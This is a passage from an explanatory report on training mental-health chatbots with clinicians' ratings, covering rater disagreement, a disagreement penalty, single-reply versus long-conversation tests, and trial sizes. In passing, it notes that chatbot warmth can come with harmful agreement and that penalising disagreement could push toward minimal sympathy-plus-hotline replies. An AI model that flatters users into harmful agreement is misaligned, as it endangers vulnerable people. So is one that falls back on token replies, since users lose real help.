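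Asking clinicians to declare their outlook before rating would help to separate these cases. The developer could then record that clinicians who put safety first gave a reply a 4, while those who stress the user's culture gave it a 2. The makers of a crisis service could rely on the clinicians whose outlook suits that service. The makers of a general assistant don't know whether its next user will be curious or in danger, and Jafari and colleagues describe choosing the right outlook during a conversation as an unsolved problem. Clinicians may also not rate as their declared outlook suggests, so a developer would have to check that the ratings differ between the groups.

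Finally, a developer can make the assistant more cautious where experts disagree. One way is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} - \lambda \, \sigma_r$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the experts' average rating, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their ratings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three experts rate one reply 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ its score drops to about 2.7, below the second reply's 3.1. This is sensible if the 1 came from someone who saw a serious danger, but the penalty wrongly rejects the better reply if the 1 came from a clinician who gives a low score to every reply without an AI disclaimer.

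The Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide, psychosis and boundaries, so the penalty would affect those subjects most. It would favour replies that no expert strongly dislikes, which could mean a short expression of sympathy and a phone number. Sending contested cases to a person instead could work for a small service, but probably not for an assistant that over a million people a week talk to about suicide.

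### New messages and long conversations

Both training studies tested their models on messages left out of training but taken from the same sources. Zhang and colleagues set aside about an eighth of their collection, and Beikzadeh and colleagues used other posts from the same Reddit data. A model can do well on such a test and still fail with a teenager who writes in new slang. Li and colleagues' approach is more demanding because their clinicians wrote questions to provoke faults they had already seen. If developers train on those questions, clinicians have to write new ones.

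Both studies also trained and tested their models on single replies, as did Lyu and colleagues with their filter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out most of what happens in therapy. Small failure rates add up over a conversation. If a model gives an acceptable reply 90% of the time and its replies are independent, it will get through 20 replies without a mistake in 12% of conversations. At 95%, it will do so in only 36%. However, Weilnhammer and colleagues showed in their experiment that real failures are not independent.

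Claude Opus 4.1 did far better on Anthropic's single messages than in its longer conversations, so a single-message test can reveal little about how a model handles a long conversation. Later models narrowed the gap, but Anthropic doesn't say whether expert ratings contributed. To find out whether training on expert ratings helps, researchers would have to train a model on experts' labels, run long conversations between it and new simulated users, and have a different group of experts judge the conversations.

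### Did users do any better?

None of these training studies followed users afterwards. Beikzadeh and colleagues say they didn't measure whether symptoms improved or whether people stayed in treatment. All the improvements described above are in ratings of replies, and a clinician can prefer a reply that makes no difference to the person who receives it.

Some research on human therapy links the qualities that experts rate to patients' outcomes. Beikzadeh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 82 samples and 6,138 clients in which more empathetic therapists had better results. They also cite correlations of 0.22 to 0.26 between outcomes and the strength of the relationship between therapist and client. Correlations of that size account for a modest 5 to 7% of the variation in outcomes, and part of the link may arise because clients who are already improving get on better with their therapists.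 A therapist's empathy over months of treatment is also very different from the warmth of a chatbot's reply, which can come with harmful agreement.

Trials of whole products can show that a product helps, but not that expert ratings are the reason. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues found substantial clinical benefits from a generative chatbot built for therapy. The trial of Tessa, whose replies specialists had written rather than rated, found small benefits. To test the effect of expert ratings, researchers would have to assign users at random to two versions of the same assistant, one trained on experts' labels and one on the crowd's.

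Such a trial would need to be very large if it measured suicide attempts. Suppose 1% of participants using the crowd-trained version would attempt suicide during the trial, and the expert-trained version would reduce this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a plan for helping participants in danger and a rule for stopping early if one version seemed to do harm.

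A trial that measured a more common outcome would need far fewer people. If 30% of users of one version and 35% of users of the other contacted a friend, a helpline or a clinician within a week, about 1,400 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Making contact is only a step towards safety, and some people who do so will get poor help. But it is something users do, and researchers could compare it with experts' ratings of the same conversations to see whether people are more likely to seek help after the replies experts prefer.
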